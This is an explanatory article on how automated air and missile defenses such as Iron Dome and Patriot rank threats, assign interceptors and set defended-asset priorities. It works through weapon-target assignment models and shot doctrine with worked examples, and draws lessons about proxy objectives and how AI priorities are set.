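# How automated air and missile defenses decide what to protect, and what this teaches about setting AI priorities

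## How an air defense system chooses what to shoot at

Air and missile defense destroys aircraft, drones, rockets and missiles before they reach the people or places they threaten. A modern defense has radars that scan the sky, computers that turn the radar returns into a picture, interceptors (missiles or other munitions that destroy incoming threats) and a crew that supervises. Software makes many of the decisions about what to shoot at because a short-range rocket lands within a minute or two of launch, and nobody can sort a crowded screen by hand in that time.

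An air defense system must choose what to shoot at because its supply of interceptors is limited. The U.S. Army, in its field manual for air and missile defense, *FM 3-01* (2020), tells planners to expect more critical places than their units can defend. Commanders and engineers therefore make many of the choices beforehand by setting prioritization rules. These rules are the weights, thresholds, map categories and orderings that determine which threats the defense engages first, or engages at all.

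Most of the public record concerns four systems. Iron Dome is Israel's defense against short-range rockets and artillery shells. *Lessons from the Iron Dome* (Shapir, 2013) describes a battery as a radar, a command center and three launchers with twenty interceptors each. One battery can defend up to 150 square kilometers, roughly a square twelve kilometers on a side, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Patriot is a mobile American system that fires on aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles, which makes sorting its targets unusually hard. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), also American, intercepts longer-range ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot. Aegis is the U.S. Navy's shipboard combination of radar, computers and missiles, and it can cover a port or landing site until land-based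 batteries arrive.

### From radar echo to launch

The Army manual divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Suppose an object comes over the horizon sixty kilometers from a battery.

The radar sends out pulses and picks up an echo. A single echo gives little more than a direction and a distance, and it could come from a bird, weather or somebody else's transmitter. As more echoes arrive, the computer joins them into a track, its running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. The crew sees only a symbol for the track, and if the computer has merged two aircraft or recorded interference as a missile, the symbol looks as reliable as any other.

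The system next classifies the object by its speed, its height, the shape of its path and the character of its radar echo. These distinguish aircraft from ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets after their motors burn out, and from anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions. This step includes discrimination, the Army's term for telling real objects of interest from decoys and clutter. The classification determines which rules apply from then on. An aircraft has its identity checked. For a ballistic missile, the trajectory is the main evidence, and the Army generally considers such missiles hostile. An anti-radiation missile threatens the crew's own radar, so the right of self-defense applies. If the computer classifies an aircraft as either kind of missile, as happened before one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crew starts from the wrong rules.

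If the target is an aircraft, the battery then tries to identify whose it is. It sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer. It also compares the flight path with the corridors, altitudes and times that planners have reserved for their own side. The U.S. Army calls evidence from the object itself, such as an IFF reply or its visible shape, positive identification, and calls the comparison with agreed routes procedural identification. Crews usually rely on a mix of the two. The Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists six labels that a Patriot battery could give a target: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile.

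A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and crews load the wrong codes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 aircraft in the area are friendly, that 2 percent of the friendly ones fail to answer, and that every hostile one stays silent. Then about two friendly aircraft and five hostile ones are silent, so more than a quarter of the silent aircraft are friendly.

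### Predicting where it will land

If the object is an unguided rocket, its motor burns for a few seconds and after that only gravity and air act on it. The computer can therefore work out the landing point soon after burnout, while most of the flight is still to come. Leave out the air for a moment. A rocket at height $h$, climbing at speed $v$ and moving forward at speed $u$, has

$$t = \frac{v + \sqrt{v^2 + 2gh}}{g}$$

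seconds left to fly, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, and it comes down a distance $ut$ ahead. At a height of 3 kilometers, climbing at 200 meters per second and moving forward at 300, it has 52 seconds left and lands about 15.7 kilometers away. Real software has to add drag and wind, which is one reason why it helps to know the type of rocket. Measurement error matters as well. If the radar misjudges the forward speed by 3 meters per second, the predicted point moves by nearly 160 meters, so what the computer really has is a patch of ground with the likeliest point somewhere in the middle. The patch shrinks as the rocket falls. So does the time left to intercept it.

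Iron Dome depends on this calculation. Its computer compares the predicted impact point with a map, and the battery lets the rocket fall if it is heading for an open area, where the defense treats an impact as harmless. THAAD's radar uses a similar test at much greater range. *FM 44-100-2*, an older U.S. Army reference handbook, describes the radar as marking a ballistic missile as a threat based on where it is predicted to land.

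A missile that can steer makes its landing point harder to predict. With a constant sideways acceleration $a$ and $t$ seconds left, it can move its landing point by about $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$. At one $g$, a gentle turn for a missile, that comes to 4.4 kilometers with 30 seconds left and more than 17 kilometers with a full minute. Because the distance grows with the square of the time left, the area the missile can reach is largest early in the flight, when a prediction would be most useful to the defender. That area may include a town, an air base and empty desert, so the defender can't safely dismiss the missile as harmless. Some ballistic missiles coast predictably at high altitude and maneuver only once they are back in thick air. The Army describes firing one interceptor at these missiles high up, before they are likely to maneuver, and another lower down, after they have probably finished.

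### Ranking, assignment and firing

By now the battery may be tracking dozens of objects. Threat evaluation is the process of judging whether each one is hostile and how much harm it could do. The Army uses the term more narrowly, for working out the intended target, impact point and time of arrival, and determines hostility in the identification step. Weapon assignment then means deciding which interceptors to assign to each threat, and how many.

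*Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework for Threat Evaluation* (Truter, 2016), a South African engineering thesis, describes software that evaluates threats and assigns weapons to them. The program scores every pairing of a threat with a defended asset, meaning a place, unit or population that the defense has orders to protect. It combines the scores into a single threat value for each track, then looks for the assignment of weapons that leaves the lowest weighted chance of threats surviving. An operator sees the result as a suggestion. Truter bases the scores on distance to the asset, course, closest point of approach and altitude. These are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what matters, which here is whether the pilot means to attack. An airliner descending toward a runway beside a defended base could score high on all of them.

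It is hard to know how closely fielded systems resemble this because, as Truter points out, their inner workings are mostly confidential. The open literature therefore describes the structure of the problem reasonably well but is a poor guide to the numbers that fielded systems use.

The shot doctrine sets how many interceptors to fire at a threat and whether to wait for the result of one before firing the next. The Army names several patterns. In shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires once, checks the result, and fires again only if the first interceptor missed. In a salvo, the crew fires two almost together because there is no time to check. In a ripple, the crew fires interceptors at set intervals. Under heavy attack, a gunner with a simple missile may fire once at each target and move to the next without checking the result.

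If an interceptor hits four times in five and misses are independent, firing one at each threat lets 20 percent through, and firing two lets 4 percent through. A defense that must keep leakage below 10 percent, the Army's own example of a design goal, therefore has to fire two. At two per rocket, an Iron Dome battery with sixty interceptors on its launchers can engage thirty rockets instead of sixty before reloading.

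The emergency order "hold fire" applies even after launch, so the crew must stop any interceptors already in the air from reaching the target if the equipment allows. "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles in flight continue. Once an interceptor has hit or missed, the crew assesses the result and may shoot again if there is time.

### Two questions, two kinds of error

This chain involves deciding both whether the object is hostile and whether it is worth an interceptor. These two decisions are easy to confuse.

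Mistaking a friendly or civilian aircraft for a hostile one can kill a friendly crew, which soldiers call fratricide, or bring down a civilian aircraft. Mistaking an attacker for a harmless aircraft lets it through. The system can also misjudge whether a threat is worth an interceptor. If it wrongly holds fire, a defended place is hit by something the system detected but did not engage. Intercepting a rocket over an empty field seems harmless at the time, but it can leave the launchers empty when a later rocket heads for a school.

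Which question is harder depends on the target. There is little doubt that a rocket fired from Gaza is hostile, so for Iron Dome nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether to use an interceptor on it. With aircraft, the harder question is usually whether the target is hostile. A bomber heading for a defended base is clearly worth a missile, but the system may have mistaken another aircraft for a bomber. Patriot is used against both missiles and aircraft, so it faces both problems, sometimes in the same minute.

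More data helps with both questions, but data alone can't settle the first. Let $p$ be the probability that a track is hostile, $F$ the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and $H$ the harm of letting a hostile one through. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + H}$$

In the IFF example, a silent track was hostile about 72 percent of the time. Two commanders with the same radar and evidence could disagree about whether to fire at it. One who thinks letting an attacker through is as bad as killing a friendly crew should fire at any track more than 50 percent likely to be hostile, including this one. One who thinks killing a friendly crew is nine times worse should hold fire, because the threshold is then 90 percent.

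In practice, commanders set this threshold in words. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defense or on orders. Units may therefore fire at a track labeled "unknown" under "weapons free", but under the other two statuses they may do so only in self-defense or on direct orders.

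### Who authorizes the shot

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot and other air defense systems, describes two of Patriot's operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which is known as a human on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

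When a distracted or uncertain operator does nothing, a threat gets through in semi-automatic mode, while a launch goes ahead in automatic mode. Crews can give an "engage hold" order, which blocks automatic fire at one target while the rest of the system stays in automatic. Hawley complains that crews have too few controls like this, and that Patriot's automatic mode is close to all or nothing.

The reason to have an automatic mode is that ballistic missile engagements, in Hawley's account, are too fast and too complex for a person to take part in each step, and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot. Hawley's early studies for the Army found automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, which are slower and much easier to mistake for something else. Even when an operator approves or refuses each launch, that control is limited because the software has already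 classified the track and ranked it against the others.

### Where values enter, and what it means to get them right

Value judgments enter the chain in at least five places.

1. The map. Planners mark what the defense protects and what counts as open. In American practice this starts from a defended asset list that a senior commander puts in order of priority. Move a boundary by a few hundred meters and some rockets stop drawing an interceptor.
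2. The asset weights, the numbers that say how much one defended asset counts against another. They do little on a quiet day. When two threats compete for the last interceptor, they can decide which place goes without.
3. The confidence that the defense requires before it fires.
4. The number of shots per threat. In a massed raid, a Patriot crew may give up the second shot at one missile because a higher-priority threat needs it.
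5. The reserve. Every interceptor a commander holds back for tomorrow's attack is a risk that somebody bears today.

Engineering can't determine the right values for these settings. Engineers can estimate how likely a rocket is to hit a power station or an apartment block, but how much worse one would be than the other is a value judgment that someone has to make, even if only by keeping the default.

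A prioritization rule is aligned, in the sense AI researchers use, to the degree that what it does matches what the people entitled to set its purpose want, on reflection, in the conditions where crews actually use it. A rule can be misaligned even when all the equipment works. For example, a map might show an industrial zone as empty after displaced families have moved in. The radar tracks the next rocket perfectly, the computer predicts the impact to within fifty meters, and the battery follows its rule and holds fire. An interceptor that simply misses is a failure of the equipment rather than the rule. If a commander weighed the alternatives and knowingly left a place undefended, a hit there may not be misalignment at all, however bad the result. The damage looks much the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of the rule and of what the people who wrote it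 wanted.

The conditions of use matter too. Hawley reports that Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit and its designers would accept almost any risk to stop a warhead. Patriot inherited that tolerance for error but works lower down, in air full of allied planes. Hawley thinks the Army never fully appreciated the difference.

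Even people within the same government can disagree about who is entitled to set the system's purpose. When Israel's military received its first Iron Dome battery, Shapir writes, it concluded that the best use was to protect strategic facilities such as its own bases, and it planned to keep the system on a base until a need arose elsewhere. Shapir considers this the most reasonable conclusion on operational grounds. Residents of the areas under rocket threat protested, and the political leadership soon ordered the military to deploy the system to protect towns and cities.

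## Mathematical models of dividing interceptors among threats

Once a commander has decided what to protect, the defense still has to divide its interceptors among the threats. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems, call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, noticed that it is closely related to assigning staff to jobs. A manager who gives each worker one job can add up how well each worker fits their job, but the effects of interceptors fired at the same missile can't be added this way. If each has a 0.8 chance of destroying the missile, the second raises the overall chance by only 0.16, because it matters only if the first misses. Manne showed that linear programming, a standard method for problems where the effects do add up, still usually comes close to the right answer.

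### Counting missiles or counting what they hit

Software that solves this problem needs an objective function, the quantity it makes as large or as small as possible. There are two main candidates. The target-based version puts a value on each incoming missile and minimizes the total value that gets through on average:

$$\min \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the incoming missiles and $j$ over the types of interceptor. $V_i$ is the value of stopping missile $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one interceptor of type $j$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of that type to fire at it. The $x_{ij}$ must be whole numbers, and the defense can't fire more of any type than it has. The product is the chance that missile $i$ survives everything fired at it.

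The asset-based version puts the values on the places below. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, maximize the expected value of the assets still standing at the end:

$$\max \sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k}\Big[1-\pi_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\Big]$$

$W_k$ is the asset weight of place $k$, $G_k$ is the set of missiles heading for it, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that missile $i$ destroys the place if the missile is not intercepted. The square bracket is the chance that the place escapes missile $i$, and the formula multiplies the brackets together because the place has to escape every missile in $G_k$.

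The two versions are equivalent if each place faces only one missile, with $V_i = W_k\pi_i$, but they differ when several missiles head for the same place. Hosein and Athans found that most of the literature used the target-based version, which is much easier to solve.

### A town and a village

Suppose three missiles are heading for a town with a weight of 10 and one is heading for a village with a weight of 4. The weights might be populations in thousands. The defense has three interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of success, and any missile that gets through destroys the place it hits, so every $\pi_i$ is 1.

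To save the town, the defense has to stop all three missiles aimed at it. Firing one interceptor at each succeeds with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, which preserves an expected value of 5.12 but gives up the village. Firing all three interceptors at the missile aimed at the village saves the village with probability $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$ and preserves an expected value of 3.97.

A target-based planner must first turn the asset weights into missile values. The obvious way is to divide the town's 10 equally among the three missiles aimed at it, at 10/3 each, and value the missile aimed at the village at 4. The first interceptor then goes to the village's missile, the most valuable. A second shot at that missile would remove only another 0.64 of expected threat value, while a shot at one of the town's missiles removes 2.67, so the other two interceptors go to two of the town's missiles. The third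 arrives unopposed and destroys the town. This plan preserves an expected asset value of 3.2.

| Interceptors for town / village | Town survives | Village survives | Asset value preserved | Missile value getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 0.512 | 0 | 5.12 | 6.00 |
| 2 / 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.20 | 5.47 |
| 1 / 2 | 0 | 0.96 | 3.84 | 7.49 |
| 0 / 3 | 0 | 0.992 | 3.97 | 10.03 |

Of the four plans, the one with the best target-based score preserves the least of the town and the village, almost 40 percent less value than the best plan, because missile value was only a proxy for what the defense was meant to protect. Counting the missiles that got through afterward wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the 3/0 and 2/1 plans both let through 1.6 on average.

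Better missile values don't fix this. If the planner values each of the town's missiles at 10, it correctly sends all three interceptors to the town. But with the same values and only two interceptors, it sends both to the town, where they achieve nothing. Firing both at the village's missile would have preserved 3.84. The value of stopping one of the town's missiles depends on whether the defense can stop the other two, so no fixed value per missile gives the right plan in both cases. In this example, the proxy leads to a bad plan only when interceptors are short. With four interceptors, the planner using the original values puts one on each missile, which is the best plan.

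The best plan also depends on the weights. Abandoning the town becomes the best choice once the village's weight passes $5.12/0.992$, or about 5.16. If the weights are populations in thousands, the village would need about 5,160 people. A planner could reach the same result with 4,000 villagers by counting each of them as about 1.29 townspeople.

### Abandoning some places to save others

Hosein and Athans call a defense preferential when it gives up some assets completely in order to defend others properly. A subtractive defense instead shoots down as many of the most dangerous missiles as it can, wherever they are heading. In their solutions, the assets worth defending have high values, few incoming missiles, or both. Under their simplifying assumptions, missiles heading for the same defended asset get equal numbers of interceptors, give or take one.

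The attacker influences which places the defender gives up. If the enemy aims a fourth missile at the town, three interceptors can't save it, and the best plan is to defend the village instead. Hosein and Athans point out that concentrating missiles on one asset can beat a subtractive defense, since at least one is likely to get through.

Preferential defense requires knowing where each missile will land. Without that knowledge, a subtractive defense is, in their view, the best the defender can do. Against a missile that steers, the defender may therefore have to allocate interceptors before knowing which place is threatened.

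*A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager* (Metler, Preston and Hofmann, 1990) describes software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American program to defend against nuclear missiles. In an explicit step, one set of algorithms chose which assets to defend and which to abandon. Another set then allocated weapons against the missiles heading for the defended assets. The possible assets included population centers, command posts and airfields, each with a value "assigned by the defense". The report doesn't explain how the defense should set those values.

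The case for abandoning places depends heavily on the assumption that one hit destroys a place completely. That is reasonable for a radar, and perhaps for a city under nuclear attack, but a short-range rocket that lands in a town kills people nearby and leaves most of the town standing. Suppose instead that each missile that gets through destroys a third of the town's value. The 2/1 plan then preserves 8.53 of the total of 14 and the 3/0 plan preserves 8.0, so the target-based planner's choice is better. Metler and colleagues likewise recommend a simpler objective that considers one missile at a time when each missile's damage is small enough to treat separately. They also gave a general formula for partial damage, but judged it too complicated for practical use.

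So the target-based objective is a bad proxy against some weapons, though accurate against others. An engineer who chooses between the two formulas is making an assumption, stated or not, about what a hit does to a place.

### Why fielded systems take shortcuts

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the target-based problem is NP-complete. The asset-based problem is at least as hard, because it includes the target-based problem as a special case. Strictly, the term "NP-complete" applies to the yes-or-no question of whether there is a plan that lets through less than a given amount of value. A computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but nobody has a method that finds such a plan quickly in every case, however large the raid. A method that did would also give fast solutions to many other hard problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Trying every plan is impractical, since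 twenty different interceptors and twenty missiles allow $20^{20}$ plans, about $10^{26}$.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual cases are easy. Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, notes that efficient exact methods exist when all the interceptors are of one type. In that case, the target-based version can be solved with a greedy method, which assigns each interceptor in turn to the missile where it does the most good. Modern software can also solve problems with mixed types quickly. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, replaces the curves in the target-based formula with short straight segments, an approach related to Manne's. Dividing 65 interceptors of three types among 14 targets this way took 0.185 seconds on a laptop.

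The asset-based version is harder because an asset's chance of survival doesn't rise smoothly as interceptors are added. In the example, the first two interceptors on the town preserve nothing and the third preserves 5.12. Because the first interceptor on the town adds nothing, a greedy method assigns every interceptor to the village's missile and preserves only 3.97, even though it uses the right objective. Hosein and Athans address this by spreading the gain evenly, as if each of the town's first three interceptors preserved a third of 5.12. Their method can fall short on at most one asset, so it works well when there are dozens. With only two it can fail badly, and on the town and the village it produces the 2/1 plan again.

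Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026) write in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* that many older air defense systems use a much simpler rule, closest threat first, because of limited computing power and the need to decide in real time. Kline counts an answer as "real time" if it arrives within the missile's flight time. Norkin's result suggests that limited computing power is now a weaker reason for using the simpler rule, at least for raids of that size, but a method that is fast on average may still be too slow if a hard case comes during an attack.

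In the example, the closest-threat-first rule engages the three nearest missiles and ignores the farthest. This is the best plan if the farthest missile is the one aimed at the village. Otherwise, the rule produces the 2/1 plan. Which place survives therefore depends on the enemy's timing. If every order of arrival is equally likely, the rule preserves 3.68 on average.

### How many shots, and when

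The models so far assume that the defender fires all its interceptors at once, but shot doctrine also covers when to fire them. Two interceptors with a 0.8 chance each stop a missile with probability $1 - (1-0.8)^2 = 0.96$, whether the crew fires them together or fires the second only if the first misses, which is called shoot-look-shoot. With shoot-look-shoot, the crew needs the second interceptor only 20 percent of the time, so it uses $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$ interceptors on average instead of two. In general, if each shot succeeds with probability $p$, a crew that fires up to $n$ shots this way uses $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$ interceptors on average. The Iron Dome battery with sixty interceptors could then engage about fifty rockets instead of thirty, with the same 4 percent chance that each rocket gets through.

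The saving depends on having time for a second shot after seeing the result of the first, and on judging that result correctly. A crew can waste an interceptor on burning debris that it mistakes for a surviving missile, or let a missile through by mistaking a miss for a hit.

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defense that fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and sees the results only when the round is over. It compares three goals: clearing all the threats as fast as possible, clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats that are already destroyed. Dividing the shots evenly among the surviving threats is optimal for all three goals if every threat is equally hard to hit, or if the defense fires no more than two shots per round.

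When threats differ, it can be better to leave the easy ones for later. In one example, the defense has three rounds of three shots against three threats, and a single shot's chance of missing is 0.9 for the first threat, 0.8 for the second and 0.1 for the third. For the best chance of clearing all three by the deadline, it should open with two shots at the hardest, one at the next and none at the easiest. Dividing shots evenly can also do badly when there is time for only one round. With ten threats, Chen and colleagues prove only that an even split achieves at least about 2.5 percent of the best possible chance of stopping them all.

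A defense may also want to keep interceptors for the next attack. Suppose it has two interceptors, a missile is heading for a place with weight $V_1$, and there is a probability $r$ of a later missile heading for a place with weight $V_2$ before new supplies arrive. A second shot now adds $p(1-p)V_1$ to the expected value preserved. Holding the interceptor adds $rpV_2$. Holding is better when

$$rV_2 > (1-p)V_1$$

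With $p = 0.8$ and two equally important places, the defense should hold the second interceptor if a later attack is more than 20 percent likely. The threshold falls to 8 percent if the village is under attack now and the town might be next, and rises to 50 percent if the order is reversed.

Kline's method for the larger version of this problem calculates how many interceptors of each type to reserve for a second salvo of unknown size. Norkin handles an uncertain attack by listing possible attack plans, giving each a probability and minimizing the average loss. Both methods need someone to supply probabilities for what the enemy will do. Chen and colleagues describe economical shooting as a way to preserve stocks, but their policies must use every available shot in every round, so a commander can't use the model to decide when to hold fire.

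### Recent simulated and learned allocators

Starý and colleagues, at the Czech University of Defence, compared closest threat first with a rule that weighs several criteria. Each simulated raid had twenty threats: ten drones, three loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before diving on a target), four unguided rockets, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. The defense had fifteen weapons, from short-range guns to long-range missiles, and each could take one shot. The new rule scored every feasible pairing of a weapon $i$ with a threat $j$ as

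$$U_{ij} = w_1P_{ij} + w_2T_{ij} + w_3C_{ij}$$

where $P$ is the chance of interception, $T$ the time to spare and $C$ cost efficiency. They ran 150 raids for each of three sets of weights, which they named aggressive, balanced and sustainable.

With the balanced weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), expected kills per raid rose from 5.91 to 6.54, about 11 percent. Leakage fell from 14.09 threats to 13.46, and the cost per expected kill fell from about €728,000 to €664,000. Total utility rose by 29 percent, but this means little because the new rule maximizes utility, which the baseline leaves out.

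It is also unclear whether the extra kills were the ones a defender would want. A cheap drone and a ballistic missile each count as one kill. The score includes a threat's danger through a coefficient in $P$ that lowers the chance of interception, so a more dangerous threat scores worse if all else is equal. In the one raid the paper plots, the best scores mostly went to medium- and long-range missiles used against the threats numbered one to thirteen, which are the drones and loitering munitions if the numbering follows the paper's list. The model has no asset weights, which Starý and colleagues leave to future work.

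*Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance*, by Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes interceptors that share information and reconsider their targets once a second while in flight. The cost of pairing an interceptor with a target combines the distance between the likely interception area and the most critical asset, the time the interceptor needs, and the speed it will have left at the end. Users can give every asset and every target a value up to 1.

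In one simulation, three interceptors faced four targets, one valued at 0.1 and the others higher. No interceptor pursued the low-value target, "as desired". In another, three interceptors faced three equally valued targets, traded assignments twice when one of the targets turned, and hit all three. Each simulation is a single demonstration, and Ostermann and colleagues give no success rates over many runs and no comparison with a simpler rule. The results therefore show that the software follows its weights, but not how much it improves defense.

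The software finds the most critical asset by dividing each asset's distance from the interception area by its value and taking the smallest result. An asset with a value of 0.1 at 5 kilometers scores 50, and an asset with a value of 1 at 40 kilometers scores 40. The software therefore treats the distant asset as the critical one, and the nearby asset has no effect on the distance term.

Other researchers want software to learn how to allocate interceptors. In reinforcement learning, a program plays through many simulated raids and adjusts itself toward whatever earns the most reward. Ostermann and colleagues cite one such allocator, presented by Merkulov and colleagues in 2024. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) instead uses a large language model to guide the assignment of interceptors. It argues that older methods are less adaptable because they choose targets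 before planning flight paths. Starý and colleagues suggest testing their own rule against learned policies, and expect a trade-off between adaptability and being able to see why the software made a choice.

A system that learns still needs an objective function, because somebody has to write the reward. If training worked perfectly, a program rewarded for the value of the missiles it destroys would learn the 2/1 plan and lose the town. AI researchers have found the same problem in many other settings.

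### What fewer shots per missile would cost

Shot doctrine greatly affects how many interceptors a war requires. *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* (Fein 2026), a report from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, estimates how many the United States would need in a war with China and argues for buying many more. Its model multiplies the number of Chinese missiles of each type by the number of interceptors per missile, then adds 30 percent for losses, malfunctions and poor distribution. By this estimate, the United States would need 19,370 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, which Patriot fires, and 5,525 THAAD interceptors, far more than it has.

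Fein then tests a shot doctrine in which defenders fire two interceptors instead of three at each ballistic missile, and fewer at most cruise missiles. Fast cruise missiles still get three, because Fein assumes they would attack the defenses. Demand falls by 21.8 percent for PAC-3 MSE and by 43.5 percent for THAAD. The PAC-3 MSE figure is less certain because Fein had to guess at China's stocks of air- and ship-launched cruise missiles from American purchases of similar weapons.

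Fein says that the change would mean more casualties, more destroyed aircraft and ships, and more damage to bases, but doesn't estimate how much more. A rough estimate can be made from the 2,750 ballistic missiles in the model. If each interceptor succeeds with probability 0.8 and misses are independent, an average of 22 missiles get through with three shots at each and 110 with two. If the probability is 0.6, the numbers are 176 and 440. Firing two shots instead of three saves 2,750 interceptors before the 30 percent allowance, which is about 31 interceptors for each additional hit in the first case and about 10 in the second. A commander would need to know which probability is more accurate to decide whether the saving is worth the additional hits, but the Heritage model doesn't include an interception probability.

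The true cost could be even higher because, as Fein points out, damaged bases launch fewer strikes against Chinese missile launchers, which leaves more missiles to intercept later. But the model also leaves out the possible saving from giving up a minor base to defend a major one, because it assigns the same number of interceptors to every missile of a given type, wherever the missile is heading.

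### Where the weights come from

In all of these studies, either the researchers choose the weights or the user supplies them. Starý and colleagues wrote three sets of weights to represent different tactical attitudes. Ostermann and colleagues tuned theirs by hand, starting from values that brought the three cost terms to a similar size. That is a sensible way to keep one term from dominating the others, but it doesn't reflect how much anyone cares about each term. Hosein and Athans, Metler and colleagues, and Norkin take asset values as given. In practice, the numbers come from commanders and governments, whose procedures the next section describes.

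When the relative value of assets is hard to estimate, Norkin suggests maximizing the chance of destroying every attacker instead. This avoids comparing a town with a village, but it doesn't help when there are too few interceptors, which is when the comparison matters most. With three interceptors against four missiles, at least one missile always gets through, so every plan scores zero. Norkin also allows a planner to require a minimum chance of destroying each threat, but in this example any minimum above zero requires at least four interceptors, so no plan qualifies.

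None of these models includes fairness between assets. Chen and colleagues' "fair allocation" divides shots evenly among incoming missiles, and their model doesn't record where each missile is heading. A town facing three missiles would therefore get three times as many defensive shots as a village facing one. To treat places fairly, a model would need a separate term, such as a limit on how much more risk one community may bear than another.

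A planner who maximizes total value gives equality no weight, but the mathematics would allow a planner to include it. Suppose the defense in the example wanted the town and the village to have equal chances of survival. No single plan achieves this, because every plan leaves at least one of them with no chance, but a lottery between plans does. The defense would choose the 3/0 plan with probability 0.66 and the 0/3 plan otherwise, which gives each place a 34 percent chance. The average value preserved falls by about 8 percent, from 5.12 to 4.73. Few commanders would want to justify a lottery afterwards, but the calculation shows how much value they would give up to treat both places equally.

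### What the arithmetic leaves out

Almost every calculation here assumes that misses are independent, which is convenient but often doubtful. Suppose that one missile in ten carries a decoy that defeats every interceptor, and that each interceptor succeeds eight times in nine against the rest. In a test with one interceptor fired at each missile, the success rate would still be 0.8. But a second interceptor for each missile would cut leakage only from 20 percent to 11, rather than to the 4 percent expected if misses were independent. A planner who had only the single-shot figure couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

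The simulations also depend on conditions their designers chose. Starý and colleagues say they checked their program for logical consistency but did not validate it against firing data. Their simulated threats fly straight at constant speed, and Ostermann and colleagues assume perfect communication between interceptors. Results like these can show that one rule beats another under the same assumptions, but not how often either would succeed in a war or which rule a fielded system uses.

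These models also have no way of checking whether the weights they are given are correct. If 2,000 people have moved into the village since the last census, its true weight is 6 and the best plan is to defend it. Software using the old census figures would still send all three interceptors to the town and report an expected value of 5.12.

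## Official doctrine and law on what gets defended

In American practice, the asset values used as inputs to the mathematical models begin with a planning process that commanders run before any threat appears. The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual for joint operations by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition on April 6, 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, though the changes the Air Force adopted from it are mostly in wording. The U.S. Army (2025) has also reissued *FM 3-01*, so some details of the 2017 and 2020 editions may be out of date.

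### From nomination to a defended asset list

The process produces two lists. The critical asset list ranks the places and units that should be protected from air and missile attack. The defended asset list ranks the ones that the available forces will cover.

A combatant commander, who is responsible for all American forces in a region, first nominates high-value assets from across the deployed forces. According to the U.S. Army, this commander considers political and geographic assets as well as military ones. The joint force commander, who runs the operation and may be the same person, then has a planning staff turn these nominations and those of the Army, Navy and other components into a critical asset list for each phase of the operation.

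To rank the assets, the staff scores each one on criticality, vulnerability and threat. Criticality is whether losing the asset would defeat the plan, delay it or make no difference. Vulnerability is how easily an attack could damage the asset and how long recovery would take. A hardened bunker therefore scores low, as does a unit that can move away or be replaced by another. Threat is the probability that a capable enemy will attack the asset or spy on it, which the staff judges from intelligence, past attacks and the enemy's doctrine.

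The Joint Chiefs call this method objective, but the weights on its criteria depend on the commander's intent and plan. Even if every score fairly reflects the evidence, the weights can change which asset ranks first. Suppose a staff scores a seaport 9 out of 10 for criticality, 4 for vulnerability and 6 for threat, and a town 2, 8 and 9. With equal weights, both total 19. Doubling the weight on criticality puts the port ahead, 28 to 21, while doubling the weight on threat puts the town ahead, 28 to 25.

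The joint force commander also sets a level of protection for each asset, meaning the probability that it escapes damage serious enough to harm the mission. Against ballistic missiles, the Army's levels run from 0, where the commander accepts the risk and provides no active defense, to 4, a nearly leak-proof defense that combines high-altitude and lower-altitude systems. Higher levels require more interceptors. Suppose four missiles are heading for a port, one hit would disable it, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of success. Firing two interceptors at each missile protects the port with probability $0.96^4$, or about 85 percent. To reach 95 percent, the commander has to fire a third at every missile, which raises the probability to about 97 percent and the number of interceptors from eight to twelve.

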